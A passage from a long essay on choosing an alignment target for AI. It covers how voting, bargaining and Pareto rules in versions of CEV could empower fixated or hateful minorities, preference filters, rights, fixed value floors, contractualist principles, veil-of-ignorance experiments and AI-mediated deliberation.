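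Suppose the AI compares N possible futures, and a fixated person gives one of them a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The variance of these utilities is (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), so the standard deviation is about 1/√N. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the favourite worth about √N units more than any other future. For someone whose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 1/√12, so the best future is worth only √12 (about 3.5) units more than the worst.

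With 100 futures, the fixated person has about 10 units, and three ordinary people can outvote them. With 10²² futures, the fixated person has 100 billion units, while eight billion ordinary people have at most 28 billion in total. The fixated person would then win even if everyone else thought that person's favourite future was the worst one. The fixated person might want something harmless, but the rule would give the same power to someone who wanted everyone else tortured.

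A number like 10²² isn't far-fetched, since an AI could vary many details of each future. But the rule is odd, because listing the same futures in finer detail changes people's influence without changing anyone's wishes. The result also depends on how ordinary people rate the futures. If they considered only 0.6 percent of the 10²² futures terrible and the rest excellent, each person would have about 13 units, and together they would narrowly outvote the fixated person. Cederborg assumes that ordinary people rate a great many futures close to their best and a great many close to their worst.

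A simple fix would be to set everyone's best future at 1 and their worst at 0, which limits the fixated person to one unit. But this wouldn't stop the 1,000 spectators, who would still win because there are so many of them.

### Bargaining with people who prefer hell

Parliamentary CEV, a version of Yudkowsky's proposal, was meant to protect minorities. It is based on the "moral parliament" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for a person torn between several moral theories. Each theory gets delegates, who bargain as if a random draw will settle each vote, with each option's chance of winning proportional to its votes. Yudkowsky adapted this for humanity by giving every extrapolated person a delegate.

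The draw solves the problem of the 51 percent, because a majority that can't be sure of winning has a reason to offer the minority something. According to Arbital, the same mechanism should let a small group of animal-rights supporters protect animals, because they could use most of their influence on the one issue they cared about.

However, if the delegates fail to agree, the draw makes a randomly chosen one dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, while the other 99 percent would all choose heaven. If heaven is worth 1, getting nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100, then without a deal the 99 percent can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the 1 percent the entire future in return for not creating hell, which would leave them with 0.

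The 1 percent would have much less bargaining power if they were merely selfish.

| What the 1 percent would do as dictator | What the others expect without a deal | The most the others would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything but hurt nobody | 0.99 | 1% of heaven's value |
| Create a hell 10 times as bad as heaven is good | 0.89 | 11% |
| Create a hell 50 times as bad | 0.49 | 51% |
| Create a hell 100 times as bad | −0.01 | All of it |

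The procedure treats people equally because every delegate has the same chance of winning the draw, but it still rewards them for wanting to do more harm. Having the AI ignore threats wouldn't help, because these people aren't bluffing and would prefer hell for the others.

In an earlier post on the same problem, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg compares two animal-rights campaigners. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff mainly wants other people to have the right morality, and would want them punished if they still chose to eat meat after full reflection. Nobody could tell the two apart in a political debate, but Jeff would have far more power in the parliament than a large number of people like Todd. The bargain could also turn victims against each other. In another of Cederborg's examples, fanatics agree to spare the heretics who will convert, and in return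 those heretics vote to let the AI torture the ones who won't.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, calling it more than sufficient reason not to bargain from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably notice such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

A commenter under the earlier post called the argument a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dominates a decision. The commenter thought the problem would disappear if there were a limit on how bad any outcome could be. Cederborg replied that one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is not a tiny chance. He also expected that a clever AI told to horrify somebody would find something far worse than that person could imagine.

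A low enough limit on how bad hell can be would help. If hell could be only as bad as heaven is good, the 1 percent could extract at most 2 percent of heaven's value. But most people would surely refuse to toss a coin between heaven and hell, even with slightly favourable odds, so this limit would misrepresent what they want.

### Acting only when nobody is worse off

As one fix, davidad suggested keeping the random draw but letting the delegates consider only Pareto improvements, which are changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off than in a world without superintelligence. This rules out hell, because it would make the people in it worse off.

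Some spiteful people could still accept a deal. A commenter under Cederborg's post imagines a fanatic who likes cake but hates to see heretics enjoy it. Suppose there are ten heretics, and the fanatic gains a point for each piece he eats and loses a point for each piece a heretic eats. If the AI gives him eleven pieces and each heretic one, everyone is one point better off, so the deal is a Pareto improvement even though it isn't fair.

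Cederborg replies with the example of Bob, whom no compensation would win over. Bob believes that any being powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and he would rather have no AI at all than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic who doesn't want to be punished. Dave is worse off if the AI punishes him, and Bob is worse off if it doesn't, so no action by the AI would be a Pareto improvement, however many options it had. Cederborg argues that among billions of people there will always be at least one such pair.

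The commenter at first thought there was an even chance of finding a way round this, for example with an AI that makes itself unable to punish Dave, but later accepted the argument. The commenter then suggested comparing each action with a world where the AI exists but does nothing. Bob would have no reason to prefer that world, since it also contains an AI that fails to punish Dave. Cederborg answered with a second Bob, who thinks a machine that never acts isn't an agent and therefore can't be unethical. This second Bob would prefer the idle machine to one that acted and spared Dave.

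Even people with no wish to hurt anyone can block every option. In another of Cederborg's examples, Intef and Ahmose follow different versions of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once took the stones of an old temple to build a newer one, and both temples are now in ruins. Intef thinks there is a sacred duty to use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Without the AI's help, a disaster will destroy the stones, but each man would rather let that happen than see an AI fail in its duty. The AI can't rebuild both temples from the same stones, so whatever it does, at least one man would have preferred the disaster.

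The argument is sound if every wish counts and a single objection is enough to block an action. We can only guess that people like Bob exist and would keep their views after reflection, but the guess seems safe. If just one person in a million kept such views, there would be about 8,000 of them. Cederborg notes that economists can still call a policy a Pareto improvement because everyone in the field quietly ignores people who would object to any improvement in the lives of heretics. AI developers could ignore these people too, but the developers would then be choosing whose objections count.

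### Leaving malicious wishes out

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities, but in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He based utilitarianism on goodwill towards other people, and argued that the hostile part of someone's personality had no claim on that goodwill. On this view, the 1,000 spectators' enjoyment of the victim's suffering would count for nothing, but their wishes for food and safety would still count in full.

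In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin draws a different line, between personal preferences, which are about what someone gets for themselves, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. If people who never swim vote for a swimming pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' wishes in effect count twice. Dworkin considers this unfair even though nobody is malicious.

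Dworkin's test has the advantage that an AI wouldn't need to judge whether a wish was spiteful. But it excludes kind wishes along with hateful ones. A mother's wish for her son to recover from an illness is an external preference. Arbital's version of CEV doesn't extrapolate animals, so it relies on people's concern for animals to protect them, and that concern is also an external preference.

Harsanyi's test keeps kind preferences but depends on motives, and people can want terrible things without malice. A commenter suggested to Cederborg that the AI could remove everyone's wish to make others worse off before the delegates started to bargain. Bob would still want Dave punished, because he objects to an unethical AI rather than wanting Dave to suffer. Cederborg adds George, who just thinks it would be nice if heretics were treated a certain way. A convincing simulation wouldn't satisfy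 George, because he cares about what really happens to them. An inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls may even believe he is being kind.

Developers could widen the filter to catch all these people. They would then have to decide how to treat the common belief that murderers deserve to suffer, which many people see as justice and others see as revenge.

Arbital proposes a filter that doesn't need a list of forbidden motives. First, the AI works out the CEV of everyone. It then holds a single vote on the result, decided by the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If the result is rejected, the AI calculates a second version that leaves out the parts of people that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. If a second vote, decided the same way, rejects this version too, the AI shuts down.

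The article describes this as poetic justice, because people who would ignore everyone else if they had the power can hardly complain when others ignore them. That seems a fair answer to a would-be tyrant. But the contributors decide when the filter applies, weighted by how much each contributed, so the final protection against malice depends on their good intentions. The filter might also miss Bob, who could care a lot about most people and still want Dave punished.

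### Whether reflection would remove malice

If malice disappeared on reflection, these filters would be unnecessary. Hatred based on a false rumour probably would disappear. A commenter under Cederborg's post thinks that extrapolation could remove most moral differences between people, because those differences come largely from what people happen to have experienced and thought about.

Cederborg doubts that this would change everyone. He builds Bob's view from common moral instincts: some people have a duty to act against wrongdoers, failing in a serious duty makes someone bad, and bad people shouldn't be in charge. For Bob, a single outrage is enough to make the AI unethical. His judgment doesn't rest on a calculation in which further reflection might find an error.

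The rule determines how far reflection would have to reduce cruelty. Under majority rule, it would only need to reduce a cruel majority to a minority. In the parliament, even one person in a thousand could demand everything if the hell they wanted was about 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good. Under a strict Pareto rule, reflection would have to leave no one like Bob.

Cederborg advises developers against choosing a method of extrapolation to ensure that Bob becomes harmless, because they would use the same method on everybody, and it could change other people's values in ways nobody foresaw. He would rather extrapolate Bob honestly and limit how Bob's wishes can affect Dave. That seems right, since otherwise "what people would want on reflection" would gradually come to mean what the developers would like them to want.

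### Rights, and what they cost

A right limits what an AI may do to someone, whatever other people want. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguishes filters on the preferences going into a decision from filters on the results coming out of it. A right not to be tortured is a filter on results. It would protect Dave from Bob, George and the inquisitor without anyone having to work out their motives, and even if reflection didn't change those motives.

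Yudkowsky feared getting some rights wrong if he wrote them into CEV, but a right not to be tortured seems safe to include. Rights do have a drawback, though, as Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Either one of them reads it or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
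|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would get more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

Suppose Prude and Lewd each have the right to decide whether they themselves read the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than be the one to read it, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. Lewd reading it therefore ranks above Prude reading it. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so if the rule also respects unanimous preferences, the ranking is circular.

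Sen proved that this is a general problem. Suppose a rule works for all possible preferences, follows unanimous ones, and lets at least two people each decide at least one personal matter. Then in some cases, the rule ranks every option below some other option.

Cederborg mentions Sen's paradox when discussing which preferences to exclude, because the paradox depends on "nosy" preferences about other people's lives. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, it would disappear. The AI could instead put rights first. Lewd would then read the book, though both would have preferred Prude to read it. Losing that bargain is a minor loss compared with the benefit of a rule that also stops 1,000 people from having one person tortured. Allan Gibbard proposed letting people give up a right when they would gain from doing so, which might let Prude and Lewd make their deal. An AI that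 allowed this would have to stop powerful people from frightening others into giving up their rights.

Someone still has to decide which matters each person has the right to control. A person's choice of what to read is an easy case. It is harder to say whether parents may decide what their child reads, or whether a believer has any say over how others treat a sacred place.

### Whether an AI can serve a group and protect its members

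Cederborg thinks all the rules he examines share one fault. An AI that does what a group wants will form goals about each member, such as what should happen to Steve. Steve has almost no influence on those goals, because he is one person among billions. If the AI adopted the goal of hurting him, it could probably get past any other protection he had. Cederborg therefore argues that a safe alignment target must give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, though he doesn't think this is enough to make a target safe.

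He then argues that an AI serving a group can't offer that influence. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants him to become someone who doesn't. They agree about everything else, all feel equally strongly about the knuckles, and have no general views about personal freedom. The AI could change Dave without side effects. It can't both do what the group wants, which means changing him, and give Dave a real say over preferences about him, which means leaving him alone.

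Cederborg says this would not surprise anyone who remembered that a group and a person are different kinds of thing. If a man called Gregg wanted to exist as a computer program, an AI that served him might destroy every cell in his body. People often assume that serving humanity must be good for individual humans, though they would not assume that serving Gregg must be good for his cells. Humanity has no will that could object to a bad definition of CEV until someone chooses a rule for settling disagreements, but people speak as if it already had one.

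The best reply is that an AI can serve a group within limits. A democratic government acts for its people even if its courts would stop it from altering Dave's personality. Similarly, an AI could follow the group's wishes on most questions and still leave Dave's personality to him. Cederborg's example shows that such an AI wouldn't do everything the group wanted. But the example makes the conflict look unavoidable partly by leaving out the concern for personal freedom that would lead many real people to side with Dave.

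This reply answers Cederborg's claim that the two aims are incompatible, but largely accepts his practical advice. Dave would be safer if the AI's designers wrote in the protection than if he relied on other people's respect for freedom. The claim that every group-serving AI would be very bad for individuals also seems too strong. Cederborg has shown that particular rules can give terrible power to a majority, a fixated person or a hateful minority. But if most people wish strangers well, a rule that limited each person's influence might treat Steve decently even though he had little control over it.

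In the discussion of the earlier post, Cederborg himself suggested counting a preference about Steve only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. This would keep most kind preferences and exclude both Bob's and George's. Taken literally, though, it would also protect attackers. If Steve plans to attack Dave, Dave's wish that someone lock Steve up wouldn't count, because it is about Steve but doesn't come from concern for him or have his approval. Cederborg offers the rule only as a direction to explore, and one could reply that Dave's wish not to be attacked is really about Dave. But then somebody must decide whom each wish is about, which is much the same as deciding what rights people have.

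### A fixed floor

The floor that Kazeev and Phan propose could also limit the harm an AI does on someone's behalf. The AI's objective is competence, which means trying to solve the user's actual problem, but it must be accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't help without breaking one of these constraints, it refuses. It would adapt to different values, such as individualism and collectivism, only when it meets the floor's requirements.

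They object to simply reflecting people's values because many harmful ones are very common. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. By their count, well over two billion adults live in populations where surveys find that most people are against accepting gay people. They also report that majorities in several countries support the death penalty for leaving Islam. A filter that caught only a few strange people like Bob would miss these common views.

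Kazeev and Phan respond to the charge that the floor is just one culture's values by arguing that each part has a test that doesn't depend on what a population prefers. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, and honesty on whether the AI's statements match its own estimates of what is true. They use "lawfulness" to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone, not that every law is just. They accept that the choice of these tests is itself the product of a tradition. They want developers, who would decide what the floor includes, to publish it with their reasons and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge it.

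The floor would block much harm, including fraud, fabricated evidence and bribery, but it is much weaker against open cruelty. According to Kazeev and Phan, consensual gay sex is a crime in 67 countries and punishable by death in roughly a dozen. A government could enforce such a law predictably, keep accurate records and be honest about its aims, and a competent AI would help it find more victims. Kazeev and Phan say that an AI may refuse lawful but harmful requests. That is surely right, but none of their four standards defines harm or gives the AI a reason to weigh it above the government's wishes.

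The floor is also meant to exclude wife-beating and caste segregation. Accurate information might persuade a man to stop beating his wife if he believes it does her no harm, but it gives him no reason to stop if he wants to harm her. To exclude him, the floor needs an explicit rule against cruelty, and that rule would need a moral justification.

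## Agreeing on principles instead of values

People can support the same rule against cruelty for different reasons. A Christian might think that cruelty offends God, a lawyer that it violates a right, and a negative utilitarian that nothing matters more than preventing suffering. Some philosophers therefore want to align AI with principles that people can accept while keeping their own values.

Gabriel, who favoured moral principles as the target for alignment, gives two reasons for looking for fair principles instead of true ones. First, no existing moral theory seems to contain the whole truth, because each leaves too much open or has implications that most people find wrong. Second, even someone who found the true theory would still have to convince people with different but reasonable views, and evidence and argument probably wouldn't be enough. The political philosopher John Rawls called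 this lasting disagreement "the fact of reasonable pluralism". If the discoverer built the theory into a powerful AI anyway, people who rejected it would have to live under it.

Gabriel's approach isn't morally neutral, because it starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which a defender of caste would deny. A compromise that every human accepts could also be terrible for those who have no say in it, such as animals. Gabriel acknowledges that past societies accepted serious injustices, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality.

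### Three ways to find fair principles

One of the three methods Gabriel takes from political theory is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. His main example is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see them as part of a contract between state and citizen, and others because they have a good record of reducing harm. Defenders of human rights have found grounds for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But human rights mostly govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of a chatbot. They also protect people against familiar threats, and AI may create new ones.

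Another method is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. In this thought experiment by Rawls, people choose their society's principles without knowing their own wealth, talents, religion or moral beliefs, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. He thought they would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes. First, everyone gets the same basic liberties. Second, inequalities are acceptable only if they are attached to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

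Harsanyi had used a device similar to Rawls's and reached a different result. Suppose an islander from the earlier example doesn't know which group she belongs to. Harsanyi would have her assume an equal chance of being any of the 100 people and choose the plan with the highest average utility, which is plan Z at 0.565. Rawls would have her guard against ending up in the worst position, which leads to the worst-off rule and its lottery.

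This difference matters for victims of cruelty. Someone with an equal chance of being the victim or any of the 1,000 spectators in the earlier example would gain about 0.009 on average, so by Harsanyi's calculation she would accept the torment unless she first excluded sadistic pleasures, as he did. Rawls's chooser would refuse it. People behind the veil still have to decide how to treat risk, even though the veil removes self-interest.

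Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. Under a strong version of that last principle, an AI wouldn't count as aligned until it benefited the world's worst-off people.

The third method is a democratic process in which people discuss the principles and vote on them. A vote shows which principles people have actually endorsed, whereas the veil of ignorance shows only what they would endorse in a hypothetical situation. Gabriel thinks this matters most for AI that makes decisions on a national or international scale.

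### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, turned these ideas into a fuller account with Geoff Keeling of Google. They reject two common answers to what an AI should aim at, which are to follow human intentions and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems affect many people besides those who operate them.
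2. The way a system operates must be justifiable to the people it affects.
3. Those people have different basic beliefs about value, so a justification that relies on one group's beliefs isn't enough.
4. Principles that come from a fair process can be justified to people who hold different beliefs.
5. Those principles are therefore the right alignment target.

Suppose a landlord wants an AI that schedules repairs to put tenants who might leave ahead of those who can't afford to move. The AI could do what the landlord intends, answer every tenant honestly and cause no obvious injury. Gabriel and Keeling could still call it misaligned, because tenants have claims too, and a fair process would probably not rank them by how easily they can leave. Korinek and Balwit's social alignment would also require the AI's effects to be acceptable to the tenants, but Gabriel and Keeling explain what makes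 those effects acceptable.

Their account still needs a way to compare claims. AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, uses the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If one tenant's claim to today's only repair slot is three times as strong as another's, always choosing the stronger claim gives the other tenant nothing, while a weighted lottery would give that tenant a 25 percent chance. The talk argues for using this kind of randomness in algorithmic decisions. But somebody has to decide how much stronger one claim is than another, which is as hard as comparing utilities between people.

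These views are forms of contractualism, which holds that a principle is justified if people could agree to it or, in T. M. Scanlon's version, if nobody could reasonably reject it. An AI can't work out what everyone would agree to before each small decision, so "resource-rational" contractualism lets it use quicker approximations when less is at stake. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation, which could identify principles and guide an AI's everyday moral reasoning.

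### Testing the veil of ignorance

Researchers can imitate part of Rawls's thought experiment. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five online studies of a tree-harvesting game. Each participant was in a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and earned more money for a bigger harvest. The other three players were computer programs, which only one study disclosed from the start. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either help the worst-placed players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the best-placed. Some chose before they knew which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

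In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. In the two largest, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6 and 2.2. For example, if half the people who knew their position had chosen to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72 percent of people behind the veil did so.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave each participant a new position and asked what they would choose in another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have earned more by switching. Of these, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to collect the most trees and would now have earned more by switching, only about three in ten kept their principle, whether or not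 they had first chosen behind the veil.

In the first study, mentioning fairness as a reason accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in people's choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent, and political orientation for no more than 2.5 percent. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. But people gave their reasons after choosing, and those who had just chosen to help the worst-off would naturally describe that choice as fair. The wording may also matter, because the veil had no significant effect when the options were called only "Principle A" and "Principle B".

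The experiment is more seriously limited for this purpose because it hid only which field each person had. Rawls's veil also hides people's religion and moral beliefs, which no experimenter can make them forget. The results therefore suggest that the veil can help with conflicts of interest, such as who gets the trees, but provide little evidence about whether it helps with conflicts of moral belief.

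Neuman (2026) also points out in *Justice After Identity* that a rich person who reasons behind a veil of ignorance still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. He reports the objection that telling people to forget their race may mean telling them to forget what racism did to them. He suggests that large language models might offer a "view from everywhere", because they have learned from the writing of many kinds of people without being any of them. He acknowledges that a model could also just repeat the views that are most common in its training data or that its developers rewarded.

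### Machine mediation

Discussion lets people keep their identities and moral beliefs, but it can be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how the United States allocates kidneys for transplant. Critics said the old system might treat older people and some demographic groups unfairly. Many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and others then produced an algorithm that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.

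*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, a system meant to speed up this kind of work and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election, with a voting rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes a set of revised statements.

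The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In a comparison of 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were trained volunteers competing for a bonus, not professionals.

People's own positions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so an 80–20 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement didn't change when people only read one another's opinions, so the mediation itself seems to have helped. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the machine didn't increase agreement by ignoring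 them.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. After discussion, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change. Mediation may therefore work worst on the questions where people need it most, though one assembly is weak evidence.

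Endorsing a statement is also different from accepting a decision. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement is useful, but an AI still has to choose what to do. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's related criticism that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus is not the purpose of deliberation.

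Later work deals mostly with scale. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that maximising approval in a large group might produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether a statement reflected 1,000 opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables in stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

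Dividing people up like this could hurt minorities if each table passed on only its majority's view. If 30 percent of people held a minority view and were seated at random, they would outnumber the others at only about five of the 100 tables. After another stage, their view would almost certainly disappear. The mediator would therefore have to give minority opinions their proper weight at every stage.

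Another limit, according to *Habermolt* (2026), is that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate for them. This would save time, but each representative would first have to be aligned with the person it spoke for.

### Public input into company rules

Companies have asked the public more directly which principles chatbots should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help draft a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements.

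Polis found two groups with different voting patterns. It scores a statement by multiplying the proportions of each group that agree with it. If one group contains 80 percent of the people, a statement supported by 95 percent of that group and 20 percent of the other scores 0.19. A statement supported by 70 percent of each group scores 0.49, although fewer people support it overall. This scoring protects the small group, but it also drops the questions that divide people most. For example, participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and the final constitution didn't settle the question.

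The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. A model trained on it performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less bias on a standard test. The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products, though the company added a principle about disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should behave. In 2025, OpenAI compared it with the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries, who ranked possible answers to questions involving values. They mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected others.

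In the constitution it published in January 2026, which is much longer than the 2023 lists, Anthropic comes close to asking for an overlapping consensus. It wants Claude to favour actions that a very wide range of people could accept, and to keep its opinions on subjects such as abortion to itself by default. But if the parties that Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has special wisdom. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec likewise has its models present the significant views on contested questions fairly. It also contains rules, written by OpenAI, that neither developers nor users can override.

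Both companies therefore promise fair treatment of people who disagree, but neither gives them a binding vote on the rules. In Gabriel's terms, the principles might be justified, but the people who live under them haven't endorsed them.

### Agreement bought with vagueness

People can agree on principles more easily when the principles are vague. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 documents on AI ethics. No principle appeared in all of them, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Gabriel asks whether such words are placeholders that hide disagreement. Two people could both demand fair AI when one wants only unbiased decisions and the other wants AI's profits shared. He adds that companies wrote the largest share of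 these documents, and that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

The same value can support both sides of a dispute. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory, which one person defends because its jobs are good for the community and another opposes because its pollution is bad for the community.

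Someone has to decide what the principle means in such cases. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial part of preference-training data, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Annotators have to choose anyway, and later the trained model does too. Razeghi argues that many of these choices become visible only in a model's answers once people are using it. If two groups accepted "be fair" because each expected its own reading to apply, the model's behaviour will disappoint at least one of them.

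Vague principles can still be useful if there is an accountable way to interpret them. Legislators often write "reasonable" into a law and leave courts to work out its meaning, with published reasons and a right of appeal. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, want similar accountability for AI. They argue that neither preference training nor training on a constitution makes an AI's answers to contested moral questions legitimate. They say people accept controversial decisions by public health officials because elected bodies oversee the officials, and because the officials can give reasons that others may challenge. Accountability of this kind seems more useful than another round of consultation on abstract principles, because it covers cases the principles don't settle.

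### Moderate answers and incompatible camps

Neuman warns that a chatbot's moderate answers can be misleading. Training rewards it for acknowledging every perspective, avoiding offence and recommending compromise. This can make it sound wise, but a single moderate answer may hide that people fall into several camps with incompatible values.

Suppose 100 people rate from 0 to 10 how strongly an AI should discourage abortion. Fifty say 0 and fifty say 10. The average is 5, the same as if all 100 had said 5, but nobody wants an AI that moderately discourages abortion. All 100 might endorse the statement "both sides deserve respect", but that wouldn't tell the AI what to do when a pregnant woman asks it to find an abortion clinic.

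A developer can avoid this mistake by reporting the camps along with what they agree on. Polis does this by grouping people who vote alike. *Habermolt* also mentions methods that choose several statements to represent a population's opinions proportionally, instead of looking for one that everyone accepts. The result is less satisfying than a consensus, but it shows the people in charge which questions they still have to decide.

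### Disagreement about procedures

Großmann objects that a fair process only moves the problem elsewhere, but he still finds it more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values. The problem he describes could repeat endlessly, because people might need a second procedure to agree on what makes the first one fair, and a third to choose the second.

People disagree about procedures. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) compares letting affected people decide what AI should be aligned with to leaving the decision to ethics experts. Gabriel asks whether a vote should represent individuals or states. The choice could easily change the outcome, because India and China have about 35 percent of the world's people but make up about 1 percent of the United Nations' member states. People also disagree about what fairness means. *Public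 justification and normatively meaningful bias* argues that people who call an algorithm biased often impose an egalitarian standard on others who may not share it.

There is still reason to expect more agreement about procedures than about outcomes. People who disagree about abortion often accept the same elections. An election affects many decisions, so those who lose on one issue can hope to win on another, or in the next election. This reason is weaker if a decision about AI is irreversible. The experiments described above don't settle the matter, because none required people with opposed moral beliefs to choose a procedure and then live with its result.

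The regress would be vicious if nobody could use a procedure until everyone had agreed on how to choose it. In practice, people start without such an agreement. Under the Articles of Confederation, any change needed the approval of all thirteen American states. The men who drafted the constitution of 1787 decided that nine would be enough to bring theirs into force. No earlier procedure authorised this, and the new constitution gained its authority as people came to accept it. (Acceptance by those who take part doesn't prove that a procedure is fair, though. Enslaved people had no say in the matter, and nor did nearly all women.)

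The regress also doesn't matter when several reasonable procedures give the same answer. The islanders' compromise plan V won under almost every rule, so they could adopt it without agreeing on which rule was best. Developers could likewise use a citizens' assembly, a vote and a veil-of-ignorance experiment to answer the same question. If all three gave the same answer, people would have less reason to argue about the method.

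If the methods gave different answers, someone would have to choose between them. Gabriel, following Amartya Sen, doesn't expect to find a perfect method, and suggests that people debate the options and support those that perform best. Großmann is right that no procedure is free of value judgments, but some are much easier to defend than others. For example, a company that let only its own executives decide would struggle to convince anyone else that the process was fair.

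### People who reject fair terms

Gabriel wants the process to include everyone who is "willing to cooperate in this venture", but some people aren't willing. Bob, who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, would reject any procedure that gave heretics an equal say. Contractualists usually reply that a principle has to be acceptable only to reasonable people, meaning roughly those who are prepared to offer others fair terms and keep to them. This stops Bob from vetoing everything, but only by excluding, before the agreement begins, people who reject equality. Like the fixed floor for malicious wishes, this exclusion rests on a moral judgment that Bob disputes.

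That judgment is easy to defend, as long as nobody claims that all of humanity agreed to the result. Bob would lose only the power to have heretics punished. Fair principles would still protect him from torture, and his wishes about his own life would count as much as anyone's.

Other dissenters deserve more sympathy. A religious man may live peacefully among people of other faiths and still believe that moral law comes from God, so no vote or thought experiment could make a principle right. He might support a principle anyway if his own tradition gives him a reason to, which is what an overlapping consensus allows. Otherwise, he might accept a truce because neither side is strong enough to impose its views. Rawls called this a modus vivendi and considered it less stable than real agreement because it depends on the balance of power. A side that gained control of a much more capable AI might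 no longer have a reason to keep the truce.

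## Separate alignment for separate groups

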